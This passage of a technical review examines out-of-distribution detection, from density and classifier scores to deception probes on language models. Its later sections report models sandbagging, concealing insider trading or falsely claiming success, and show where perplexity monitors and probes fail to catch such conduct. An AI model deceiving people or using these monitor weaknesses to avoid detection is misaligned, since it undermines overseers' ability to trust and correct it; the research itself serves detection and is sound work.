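Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found the same problem with DNA in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments will keep receiving fragments from species that nobody has catalogued. The researchers trained an autoregressive model on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, then tested whether it could recognise fragments from 60 classes discovered after 2016 as unfamiliar. Density alone gave an AUROC of 0.626. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which varies from 16.5% to 75% between bacteria and is little help in telling whether a species is new.

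Their answer was to train a second model of the same design on the same fragments after changing some letters at random, typically 10% to 20% of them. The changes destroy the longer patterns that distinguish one kind of bacterium from another but leave the overall mix of letters roughly intact. The score is the difference between the two log densities:

log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the background model. A low score suggests an unfamiliar input.

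Suppose a fragment from a known bacterium has a log density of −330 under the main model and −340 under the background model, while one from a new bacterium has −320 and −321. Plain density ranks the new fragment as more normal. Subtracting the background log density from the main one gives 10 for the known fragment and 1 for the new one, which correctly ranks the known fragment as more normal. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that this tends to work because the entropy of the incoming data appears in both models' average log densities and cancels.

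On the bacteria, the AUROC rose to 0.755. The false-positive rate at 80% recall fell from 66% to 47%, so a detector that catches four-fifths of the new fragments still flags nearly half of the known ones. Detection was generally worst for the new classes genetically closest to known ones. The gain was much larger on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931.

The bacteria result also used some examples of new bacteria. Ren and colleagues chose how many letters to change, and how strongly to restrain the background model's weights, by testing on 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, which were different from those in the final test. A developer without such examples could tune on simulated ones, which Ren and colleagues also tried.

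Zhang and Wischik treat the compressor and the background model as two more guesses at the density of failures in the likelihood-ratio test. A guess that works for one kind of unfamiliar input may be wrong for another.

### High density in a very thin region

Kamkari and colleagues argue that because the models never generate images of house numbers, the region around such images must hold almost no probability. If the density there is high, the region must therefore have almost no volume.

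They illustrate this with two clouds of points in three dimensions. The normal cloud is a flat disc, wide in two directions and very thin in the third. The other is a needle, as long as the disc is wide and very thin in two directions. Suppose the disc's width and the needle's length are both 10 million times their thickness, and only one sample in a million comes from the needle. The density at the centre of the needle is still about ten times that at the centre of the disc.

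The needle has a local dimension of one and the disc has a local dimension of two, where local dimension is the number of directions in which one can move from a point without leaving the dense region. Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local dimension of a picture from the trained model itself, by counting the directions in which the model's output varies noticeably. Their detector flags an input if its density is low, or if its density is high but its local dimension is low.

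They compared this detector with the earlier repairs on a single type of flow. The figures are AUROCs.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | Plain density | Complexity correction | Background model | Density and local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 | 0.655 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 |
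| SVHN | CelebA faces | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 | 0.996 |

The lower half of the table is more worrying for the older corrections, because plain density is nearly perfect there and both corrections make it worse. Researchers had often left these pairs out of their comparisons because they looked easy. The background model may have done poorly partly because Ren and colleagues used it with PixelCNN++ rather than a flow, but a correction that depends on the type of model is still hard to trust without examples to check it on.

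Local dimension avoids that damage but still performs poorly on faces, with an AUROC of 0.655. Even this figure is probably too high, because the detector has two thresholds and the AUROC uses the best pair for each false-positive rate. Finding the best pair requires already having the unfamiliar pictures.

### Would a better model solve it?

If CIFAR-10's source can never produce a house number, the true density of house numbers is zero and a perfect model would flag them all. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath therefore blame inaccurate models. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that inaccuracy may be part of the problem, since with a perfect model and no overlap the KL divergence would be infinite. Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the main cause, but agree that the model is wrong about the house numbers. They argue that the error covers so little volume that the model can be good everywhere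 else. The two sides disagree less than it seems. Neither gives much reason to expect ordinary training to remove the error, because training only rewards high density on normal data.

Li and colleagues offer some evidence that detectors should not aim to model normal data accurately. They fitted Gaussian densities to the internal features of an ImageNet classifier, then deliberately made the fit worse by replacing the measured spread of the features, in steps, with an equal spread in every direction. Detection improved at each step.

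Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a more basic objection. Density depends on the coordinates in which a developer records the data, as with decibels and energy. If a reversible function f converts x to new coordinates, the density becomes

p(x) / |f′(x)|

in one dimension, because stretching an interval spreads the same probability over a greater length. Take a reading from N(0, 1) and record its percentile instead. A reading of 0 becomes 50 and a reading of 4 becomes 99.997. No information is lost, but percentiles are spread evenly, so every reading now has the same density. A low-density alarm can no longer prefer 4 to 0, and a typicality test passes everything. Le Lan and Dinh show that a similar conversion exists in any number of dimensions under weak conditions, and that others can produce whatever ranking of densities one likes.

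Pixels, compressed files and a network's features are all reasonable ways to represent data, but they give different densities, so the problem arises even though nobody in practice chooses coordinates to defeat the detector. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that developers should state their assumptions about anomalies instead of leaving them to the choice of format. A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor, but the developer still has to choose the second density.

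Montazeran and Köthe use a score that depends less on coordinates. For each input, they calculate the gradient, which indicates how much one more training step on that input would change each layer of the model. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce larger gradients. They report nearly perfect AUROCs on almost all the image pairs they tested, often with models stopped early in training. These results are promising, but the pairs come from the same few datasets of small images that influenced the earlier fixes.

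*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) proposes another repair based on entropy. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the older methods for reducing each input to one or a few numbers calculated from its overall density. Its own method uses a model built from many small density calculations and keeps the result of each one, but it judges inputs in batches.

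### Perplexity and long texts

A language model is an autoregressive density model for text. It gives each token, a word or piece of a word, a probability based on the tokens before it. The token's surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability. A token with a probability of about 1 in 7 has a surprise of 2 nats, and one at about 1 in 3,000 has a surprise of 8 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so high values mean unexpected text.

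Averaging hides short anomalies. Take a message of 200 tokens in which 195 have a surprise of 2 nats and five, perhaps a strange instruction in the middle, have a surprise of 8. The average is

(195 × 2 + 5 × 8) / 200 = 2.15 nats,

compared with 2.00 if every token were ordinary. Perplexity rises only from 7.4 to 8.6, which is easily within the normal variation between one writer and another. In a message of 20 tokens, the same five would raise the average to 3.5 nats and perplexity to 33.

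Adding up the surprise instead of averaging it doesn't help, because the total grows with length. The message above totals 430 nats, but so does an ordinary message of 215 tokens. A detector can look for the most surprising run of five tokens, which would average 8 nats here, but names, typing errors and snippets of code also produce such runs. A 200-token message contains 196 overlapping runs of five, so if a threshold flags one normal run in 1,000, it could flag as many as 20% of normal messages of that length. To get back to 1%, the developer has to raise the threshold and miss some real anomalies.

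Faulty text, like the house numbers, can get a higher likelihood than normal text. When a faulty assistant keeps repeating one sentence, each repetition is easier to predict than the last, so perplexity falls. An alarm for unusually low perplexity would catch this, just as a typicality test catches flat pictures. It would not catch an assistant that reports success in ordinary words after a function call has failed. A language model given the error message may well assign "succeeded" a low probability. But if that token has a surprise of 8 nats in a 200-token reply whose other tokens average 2, the average rises only to 2.03.

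## Do a classifier's confidence and features reveal unfamiliar inputs?

A detector built on a classifier might be harder to mislead than a density model, because a classifier learns mainly what it needs to tell its classes apart. A density model has to learn every detail of its inputs, including ones such as plain backgrounds that have little to do with the task. Classifier-based detectors also need little extra computation, because most are post-hoc, meaning that they calculate a score from numbers the trained network already produces.

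An image classifier condenses each picture into a list of features, often 512 or 2,048 numbers from its second-to-last layer. The last layer converts the features into logits, one number for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Detectors use the logits, the features or both.

### Scores from the logits

The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

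p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class. The detector flags an input when its MSP is low. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this method in 2016 as a simple baseline. If a classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.98 for cat, 0.01 for dog and 0.01 for truck, the MSP is 0.98. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the MSP is 0.40 and the picture counts as less familiar.

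Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the MSP ignores the overall level of the logits. The energy score keeps it:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A higher energy means a less familiar input. The logits 10, 0, 0 and the logits 1, −9, −9 both give a top probability of 0.9999, but their energies are −10 and −1, so only the energy score rates the second input as less familiar. A picture without the features of any known class should produce low logits for every class, but training doesn't guarantee this because the usual loss function depends only on the probabilities, not on the overall level of the logits.

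The energy also equals log(MSP) minus the largest logit. When a classifier is nearly certain, log(MSP) is close to zero, so the energy is approximately the negative of the largest logit. Detectors that use only the largest logit therefore tend to get much the same results as those that use the energy.

### Scores from the features

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of a class, in units of how much the features normally vary in each direction. The detector calculates the average μ_c for each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around those averages. The score for an input with features f is the squared distance to the nearest class:

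min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

Suppose a class has two independent features with variances 9 and 1, and its average is (0, 0). The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(9/9) = 1 and √(9/1) = 3, so (0, 3) is much more unusual for the class. The same calculation works on the activations of any network, including a language model.

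Relative Mahalanobis distance also fits one Gaussian to all the classes together and subtracts the distance under that Gaussian, much as the DNA detector subtracted a background model's score.

Both versions assume that each class forms a single oval cloud. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this assumption by storing the features of the training pictures and measuring how far a new input lies from the closest of them, or from, say, the fiftieth closest. Suppose one class consists of two tight clumps at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), so that its average is (0, 0). An input at (0, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but its nearest-neighbour distance is about 3 because no training picture is near it. The drawback is that storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures takes about 2.5 billion numbers. The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark paper by Zhang and colleagues also warns that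 stored features make a detector more vulnerable to privacy attacks.

### What the benchmarks show

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compare about 40 methods on the same classifiers and pictures. The four sets of normal data are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 1,000-class ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For full ImageNet, the near-OOD pictures come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 pictures in 980 other classes, and NINCO, which has 5,879 pictures selected by hand. The far-OOD pictures come from iNaturalist (photographs of living things), Textures and the general photo collection OpenImage-O. Many scores have settings, which Zhang and colleagues tune on a separate set of OOD pictures whose classes do not appear in the tests. This is fairer than tuning on the test pictures, but it still requires OOD examples that a developer may not have.

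Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) give more recent results on the same benchmark in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. Their detector, which extends Outside-the-Box, records the range of each feature within clusters of training pictures and counts how many of a new input's features fall outside the best-fitting box. They did not tune it on OpenOOD's validation pictures, but they did compare design options on the CIFAR test sets. The table gives AUROCs for ResNets, a common family of image classifiers. The energy row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used the same networks.

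| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| SCALE (rescales activations before scoring) | 0.848 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.965 |
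| Bounding boxes, weighted by class probability | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.786 | 0.951 |

No score is best everywhere. SCALE leads on ImageNet but does worse than plain MSP on CIFAR-10, while nearest-neighbour distance does well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on near-OOD images for ImageNet. The type of network matters at least as much. On near-OOD images, Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.554 with a ResNet-50, barely better than guessing, but 0.790 with a vision transformer. ASH, a relative of SCALE that alters activations before scoring, has a far-OOD AUROC of 0.957 with the ResNet-50, 0.516 with the same transformer, and 0.446 with another transformer, which is worse than guessing. A developer who picks a score from a published ranking can therefore get one that is no better than guessing on their own network, and they can't discover this by testing on normal data alone.

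Detectors with good AUROCs can still raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the near-OOD images for ImageNet, SCALE has to flag 60% of the normal ones. To catch 95% of the far-OOD images, it has to flag 17%. AUROCs averaged over several test sets also leave out large differences between them. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), ViM, a score that combines features and logits, has an AUROC of 0.90 on NINCO and 0.76 on SSB-hard for the same ImageNet classifier, though both test sets count as near-OOD.

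Some of the apparent errors come from mistakes in the benchmarks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that cleaning 11 popular OOD test sets cut the average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's OOD pictures included one of the classifier's own training classes, and that correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Detection remains hard even with cleaner data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* tested 21 detectors on its own OOD pictures, which come from ImageNet's validation set, and the lowest FPR@95 for any combination of detector and classifier was 64.4%.

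### When harmless changes count as normal

In the results so far, only new classes count as OOD, and the normal test pictures look like the training pictures. Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which keeps the same OOD pictures but adds more varied pictures of known classes to the normal data. Some are blurred or otherwise corrupted, some show the class in another style, such as a drawing, and some are new photographs that other researchers collected.

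On ImageNet, the AUROC of MSP fell from 0.760 to 0.608 for near-OOD pictures and from 0.852 to 0.723 for far-OOD ones. The near-OOD figure fell by more than 10 points for most methods. Training on artificially varied pictures helped somewhat, but the best combination of training and score reached 0.697, which is still poor. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found the same weakness in detectors based on CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text. It was worse in CLIP detectors trained on a few normal pictures per class than in those given only the class names.

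Whether these alarms are false depends on what the detector is for. In the full-spectrum test, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 76% to 54%, so it must have mislabelled a large share of the altered pictures. Guérin and colleagues judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards, so they would count alarms on the mislabelled pictures as correct. Zhang and colleagues count them as mistakes. In contrast, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes a test in which the detector is supposed to flag sketches and other restyled pictures of known classes. A detector that improves on one of these two tests may well get worse on the other.

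### Doubt about the label

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not fix these detectors, because the detectors measure the wrong thing. A low MSP means that the classifier is unsure which of its known labels applies, not that it is unsure whether the input belongs to any known class. A classifier can be unsure how to label an input from a known class, and it can confidently label an input that belongs to none.

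A classifier can have low confidence on familiar pictures. A photograph of a desk may show both a keyboard and a mouse, which are separate ImageNet classes, and a good classifier might give each a probability of 0.5. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the ImageNet pictures to which several labels apply. These pictures had logit-based scores that indicated much less familiarity than those of other ImageNet pictures. When Li and colleagues used the scores to separate the multi-label pictures from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes outside the 1,000 used in training, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

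A classifier can also be confident about unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with almost the same spread of confidence as for real trucks. Larger ImageNet classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped patterns as about normal pictures, and every logit score was close to chance at telling the two apart. Across 14 networks and three OOD test sets, MSP missed 66.5% of the OOD pictures on average when the threshold was set to flag 5% of normal pictures.

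The same was true of text. BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, was given sentence pairs from SNLI, a different collection made up of image captions. At the same 5% threshold, the logit scores missed 95% to 96% of these pairs, no better than flagging pairs at random. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data and BART may have classified most of the pairs correctly. But the scores also missed more than 80% of the pairs from a question-answering collection, where the task does differ.

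The objection is strongest if the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs. If the aim is to catch errors, doubt about the label is useful, since a classifier that gives two labels similar probabilities is more likely to pick the wrong one. Lu and colleagues treat finding wrong predictions on familiar inputs as a separate task, misclassification detection. A monitor that has to catch errors on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs might reasonably use MSP for the familiar ones. The dogs labelled as trucks are a problem for either aim, because they are unfamiliar inputs that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

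### Features that separate only the known classes

A classifier only needs to learn features that help it tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. It never had to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from pictures of the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537. If dogs and cats have the same features, no formula applied to those features could do much better.

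Li and colleagues measured how much information is missing in larger networks, using four ImageNet classifiers (two ResNets and two vision transformers). For each network and each OOD test set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labeled features of both normal and OOD pictures, then tested it on pictures it had not seen. Even with labeled OOD examples, the oracle could not clearly separate normal from OOD pictures on the harder sets. The researchers call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC an irreducible error.

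"Irreducible" is probably too strong. The oracle draws only a flat boundary, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector can follow a curved one. The oracle also uses only the second-to-last layer, and earlier layers may retain information that later ones discard. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added features from the last three convolutional layers, their AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.83 to 0.90 for far-OOD pictures but fell from 0.80 to 0.77 for near-OOD ones. Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which near-OOD pictures share with the normal ones.

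Even when the features capture the difference, a developer with only normal data does not know which features to check. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and a new class shifts one of them by 4. The squared Mahalanobis distance for normal pictures averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The new class raises that average by only 16, or half a standard deviation, so the AUROC is about 0.64. If the developer kept only 32 features, including the one that shifts, the standard deviation would be 8, the same increase would be two standard deviations, and the AUROC would be about 0.88. If the 32 features did not include the one that shifts, the AUROC would be 0.5.

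Li and colleagues ran this comparison on the four ImageNet classifiers. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the normal and OOD features together, then kept the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave the highest AUROC. Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle, so most of the avoidable error came from irrelevant features.

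But choosing the directions required the OOD pictures, and the choice did not transfer to other datasets. With one transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to discount irrelevant directions using only normal data. They improved on plain Mahalanobis distance for the ResNets, but for the transformers they were about the same or worse. *Decodable but Not Detectable* found a similar gap between oracles and detectors on a different set of benchmarks.

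Adding a confidence score to a feature score does not reliably help. Li and colleagues put maximum softmax probability (MSP) and Mahalanobis distance on a common scale and summed them. The sum did better than either score alone on Textures with some networks, but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. Both scores can miss the same input because the network calculates its logits from its features, so a dog with the features of a cat also has the logits of a cat.

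### Disagreement between networks

One reply to this critique is to use several networks. In a deep ensemble, developers train perhaps five copies of a classifier from different random starting points and average their probabilities. The copies should agree on familiar inputs, since they learned from the same data, but may generalise differently on unfamiliar ones.

The averaged probabilities alone do not show why an ensemble's prediction is uncertain. Suppose two networks each give cat and dog a probability of 0.5, because the picture is ambiguous. The average is 0.5 for each class. It is also 0.5 if one network gives cat a probability of 1 and the other gives dog a probability of 1. To distinguish these cases, researchers calculate the entropy of the averaged probabilities and subtract the average entropy of the individual networks. The result, called the mutual information, is 0 in the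 first case and 0.69 nats in the second. It measures disagreement between the networks, or epistemic uncertainty, separately from ambiguity in the picture. This partly answers the objection about desks with a keyboard and a mouse.

Ensembles improve detection. *probly* (2026) found that they clearly outperformed a single network with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes them as the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty, but adds that their advantage shrinks once the individual networks' probabilities are properly calibrated. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a five-network ensemble trained on records of intensive-care patients detected records of newborns as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.701 using MSP and 0.752 using mutual information. Newborns differ greatly from most patients in intensive care,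 so 0.752 is a modest result, and it comes from a single trained ensemble.

Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited normal data, the networks would agree completely and the ensemble would never flag an input, though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They demonstrated this with a classifier trained to tell aeroplanes, dogs and trucks apart. They fitted only its last layer, using a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. As the training data grew, the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

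The experiment may exaggerate the problem for ensembles of full networks, because a single linear layer has little room to vary once it has plenty of data. Even unlimited normal data would determine a large network's outputs only on normal inputs, so networks with different starting points could still disagree on other inputs. But they might not. If every network learns to recognise trucks by features that some dogs share, they will all confidently classify those dogs as trucks.

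### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself, by adding a penalty for confidence about the collected outliers to the training loss:

loss = (average loss on normal pictures) + α × (average loss on outliers).

For an outlier, the target is an equal probability for every class, or 0.1 each with ten classes. The weight α controls how much the outliers count, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to compare the result with ordinary training.

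| Normal data | Near-OOD, ordinary training | Near-OOD, outlier exposure | Far-OOD, ordinary training | Far-OOD, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.907 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.883 | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 | 0.848 | 0.901 | 0.890 |

For near-OOD pictures, outlier exposure had the highest AUROC in the comparison on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For far-OOD pictures on CIFAR-100, several methods that use no outliers did better, including nearest-neighbour distance, with an AUROC of 0.824. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 to the choice of outliers, which resemble one of the near-OOD test sets but share no classes with it. They did not try outlier exposure on full ImageNet, because it is hard to find outliers that differ from both its 1,000 classes and the test pictures. The same difficulty would arise for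 a deployed system with a broad range of normal inputs.

When Li and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, detection improved on most of the test sets with new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. But the classifier's accuracy fell by over 10% on altered pictures of known classes, such as noisy ones. The network had learned to assign low confidence to a wide range of unusual pictures, including some that it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

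Giving the outliers a class of their own has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

### Larger models

A network that has learned from more varied pictures should have more features, including some that happen to distinguish new classes. Li and colleagues tested this with 12 networks of increasing size. The largest was a version of DINOv2, a vision model that learned from 142 million pictures without labels. Scale helped a great deal. A detector based on the largest logit, with its threshold set to flag 5% of normal pictures, missed 85% of ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-18 and 45% with the largest DINOv2. However, the oracle's AUROC was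 still more than five points short of perfect, and the best available detector was well short of the oracle.

Some of the benefit may come from having seen the test classes before. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that detection of ImageNet-OOD jumped among those first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes, while their accuracy on normal pictures hardly changed. This helps a developer if the new inputs will resemble something in the pre-training data, but it provides little evidence about inputs that are also new to the large model.

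Text-and-image models also detect far-OOD inputs better than near-OOD ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP to compare each picture with the names of the normal classes and with a list of other words. With ImageNet as the normal data, its detector has an AUROC of 0.967 and an FPR@95 of 18% on Textures (far-OOD), compared with 0.842 and 61% on NINCO (near-OOD).

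## Can a probe trained on contrasting examples catch a different failure?

Developers can use a contrastive probe to choose which direction to check in a network's activations when they have no examples of the failure. The developer writes pairs of cases that differ in one property, such as honesty, and finds the direction in the activations that separates them. The developer hopes that a failure missing from the pairs will move the activations in a similar direction.

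### Building a probe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, follow a recipe for deception probes that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025:

1. Write two system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other a deceptive person.
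2. After each prompt, insert the same true statement as the model's reply, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth.
3. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. Without its ending, the statement could still turn out true or false.
4. Average the activations over those tokens, which leaves one list of numbers for each text.
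5. Repeat this for a few hundred statements and fit a classifier that separates the honest lists from the deceptive ones.

The probe skips the system prompt's tokens because the words "honest" and "deceptive" would reveal the label. The reply's activations still differ between the two texts because the model processes the reply with the prompt in context.

The simplest classifier is the difference of means. If μ₊ is the average of the deceptive lists and μ₋ the average of the honest ones, the direction is

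θ = μ₊ − μ₋,

and a new case with activations x gets the score θᵀx, its projection onto that direction. Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two members of each pair share, such as the subject of the statement. Logistic regression instead searches for the weights w and offset b that best predict the labels through

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀx + b))).

Logistic regression's score is also a projection, like the difference of means, but it can give less weight to noisy directions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better at detecting sycophancy.

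The choice of pairs matters more than the formula. In the sycophancy data that Bajwa and Poesio used, a professor states a belief and asks what the model believes. If every candid reply disagreed with the professor, the probe could learn to recognise agreement rather than sycophancy. So in 29% of the candid examples, the professor is right and the model honestly agrees.

An older method, contrast-consistent search, tried to find a direction for truth without any labels. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022. They completed each yes-or-no question once with "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe whose two probabilities p₁ and p₂ minimise

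(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term requires the two answers to have opposite truth values, and the second stops the probe from giving both answers a probability of 0.5. Truth satisfies these conditions, but so does any other property that one answer has and the other lacks. The method also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true".

A contrastive probe fits a direction to a network's existing activations without changing the network. Contrastive representation learning has a similar name but trains the network itself, pulling the features of matching items together and pushing those of mismatched items apart, as in CLIP.

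### Failures at right angles to the probe

Suppose a model has only three activations. Honest replies average (1, 2, 1) and deceptive replies average (3, 3, 3), so the difference of means is (2, 1, 2). The average honest reply scores 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 6 and the average deceptive reply scores 15. A developer might set the threshold halfway between these scores, at 10.5.

A new failure shifts the activations by (3, −2, −2), from (1, 2, 1) to (4, 0, −1). This shift is longer than the one between honest and deceptive replies, about 4.1 against 3, but it is at right angles to the probe, so the score is 8 + 0 − 2 = 6, the same as for an average honest reply. Another failure might shift the activations by (−2, 1, 0), which lowers the score to 3, so it would score as more honest than an average honest reply.

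Between these extremes, the change in score depends on the cosine of the angle between the failure's shift and the probe. Suppose honest scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the deception in the training pairs raises them by 4. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe catches 95% of that deception. An equally large shift with a cosine of 0.5 raises the score by only 2. The AUROC is still 0.92, but recall falls to 37%. With a cosine of 0.1, recall is under 3%.

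Real models have thousands of activations, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to perpendicular. A probe can therefore detect a new failure only if the model encodes it in much the same way as the failures in the pairs. A detector that measures distance from normal activations in every direction does not need this similarity, but it also picks up harmless variation.

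### One deception probe or several?

Early results suggested that different kinds of deception share a direction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on short facts and tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 in these tests, though it sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

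Natarajan and colleagues got much weaker results when they applied the same method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B. The mean AUROC across ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies was 0.689, and the score on sandbagging was 0.518. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know, the score was 0.374, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe also flagged innocent fiction. In one case, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX, and the probe scored the answer as deceptive.

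They then tried other system prompts. Some reworded "be honest" and "be deceptive" in general terms, while others each described one of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure.

| Probe | Mean AUROC on the ten datasets | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompts | 0.689 | |
| One probe for all datasets | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

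For the last row, Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, so the row shows what is possible if the developer already knows which probe suits each dataset. Some of the gain is probably luck. The probe that did best on half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The researchers also had a model act out each of the 16 types. The probe for the matching type was among the top three in eight of the 16 cases and beat the default probe in 12. Knowing the type in advance therefore helps, but a developer worried about an unforeseen failure does not know its type. Even the single probe for all datasets required examples of deception from three of the ten datasets.

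The system prompts mattered far more than any other choice. Across 2,000 probes, they accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. When the researchers repeated the test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the prompts accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice, but they suggest that collecting more facts would help little.

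The activations did contain the necessary information. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on labelled examples from the same dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Training on only the contrasting pairs gives a probe that reads the wrong direction in the activations.

### Deception or the instruction to deceive?

Natarajan and colleagues found that the prompts were important and concluded that their probes detect an intent to deceive. A simpler explanation is that the probes detect the instruction in the prompts.

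A probe's success on a new subject is little evidence of whether it can catch a different failure. *Rift* (2026) found that a probe trained on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. But it warns that the probe may have learned the structure of the prompts, which was the same for every subject.

Kumar (2026) tested this more directly in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* by telling Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions falsely. The models gave the correct answer anyway in 29% to 41% of cases. For the largest model (27 billion parameters), the probe's AUROC was 1.000 when the model had lied and 0.998 when it had answered correctly. The probe therefore responds to the instruction, whether or not the model deceives. Such a probe could detect that someone has told a model to lie, but a deployed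 model that starts deceiving people by itself has no such instruction.

Kumar also trained probes on three forms of deception and tested each on the other two. These are the AUROCs for the largest model:

| Trained on | Instructed false answers | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

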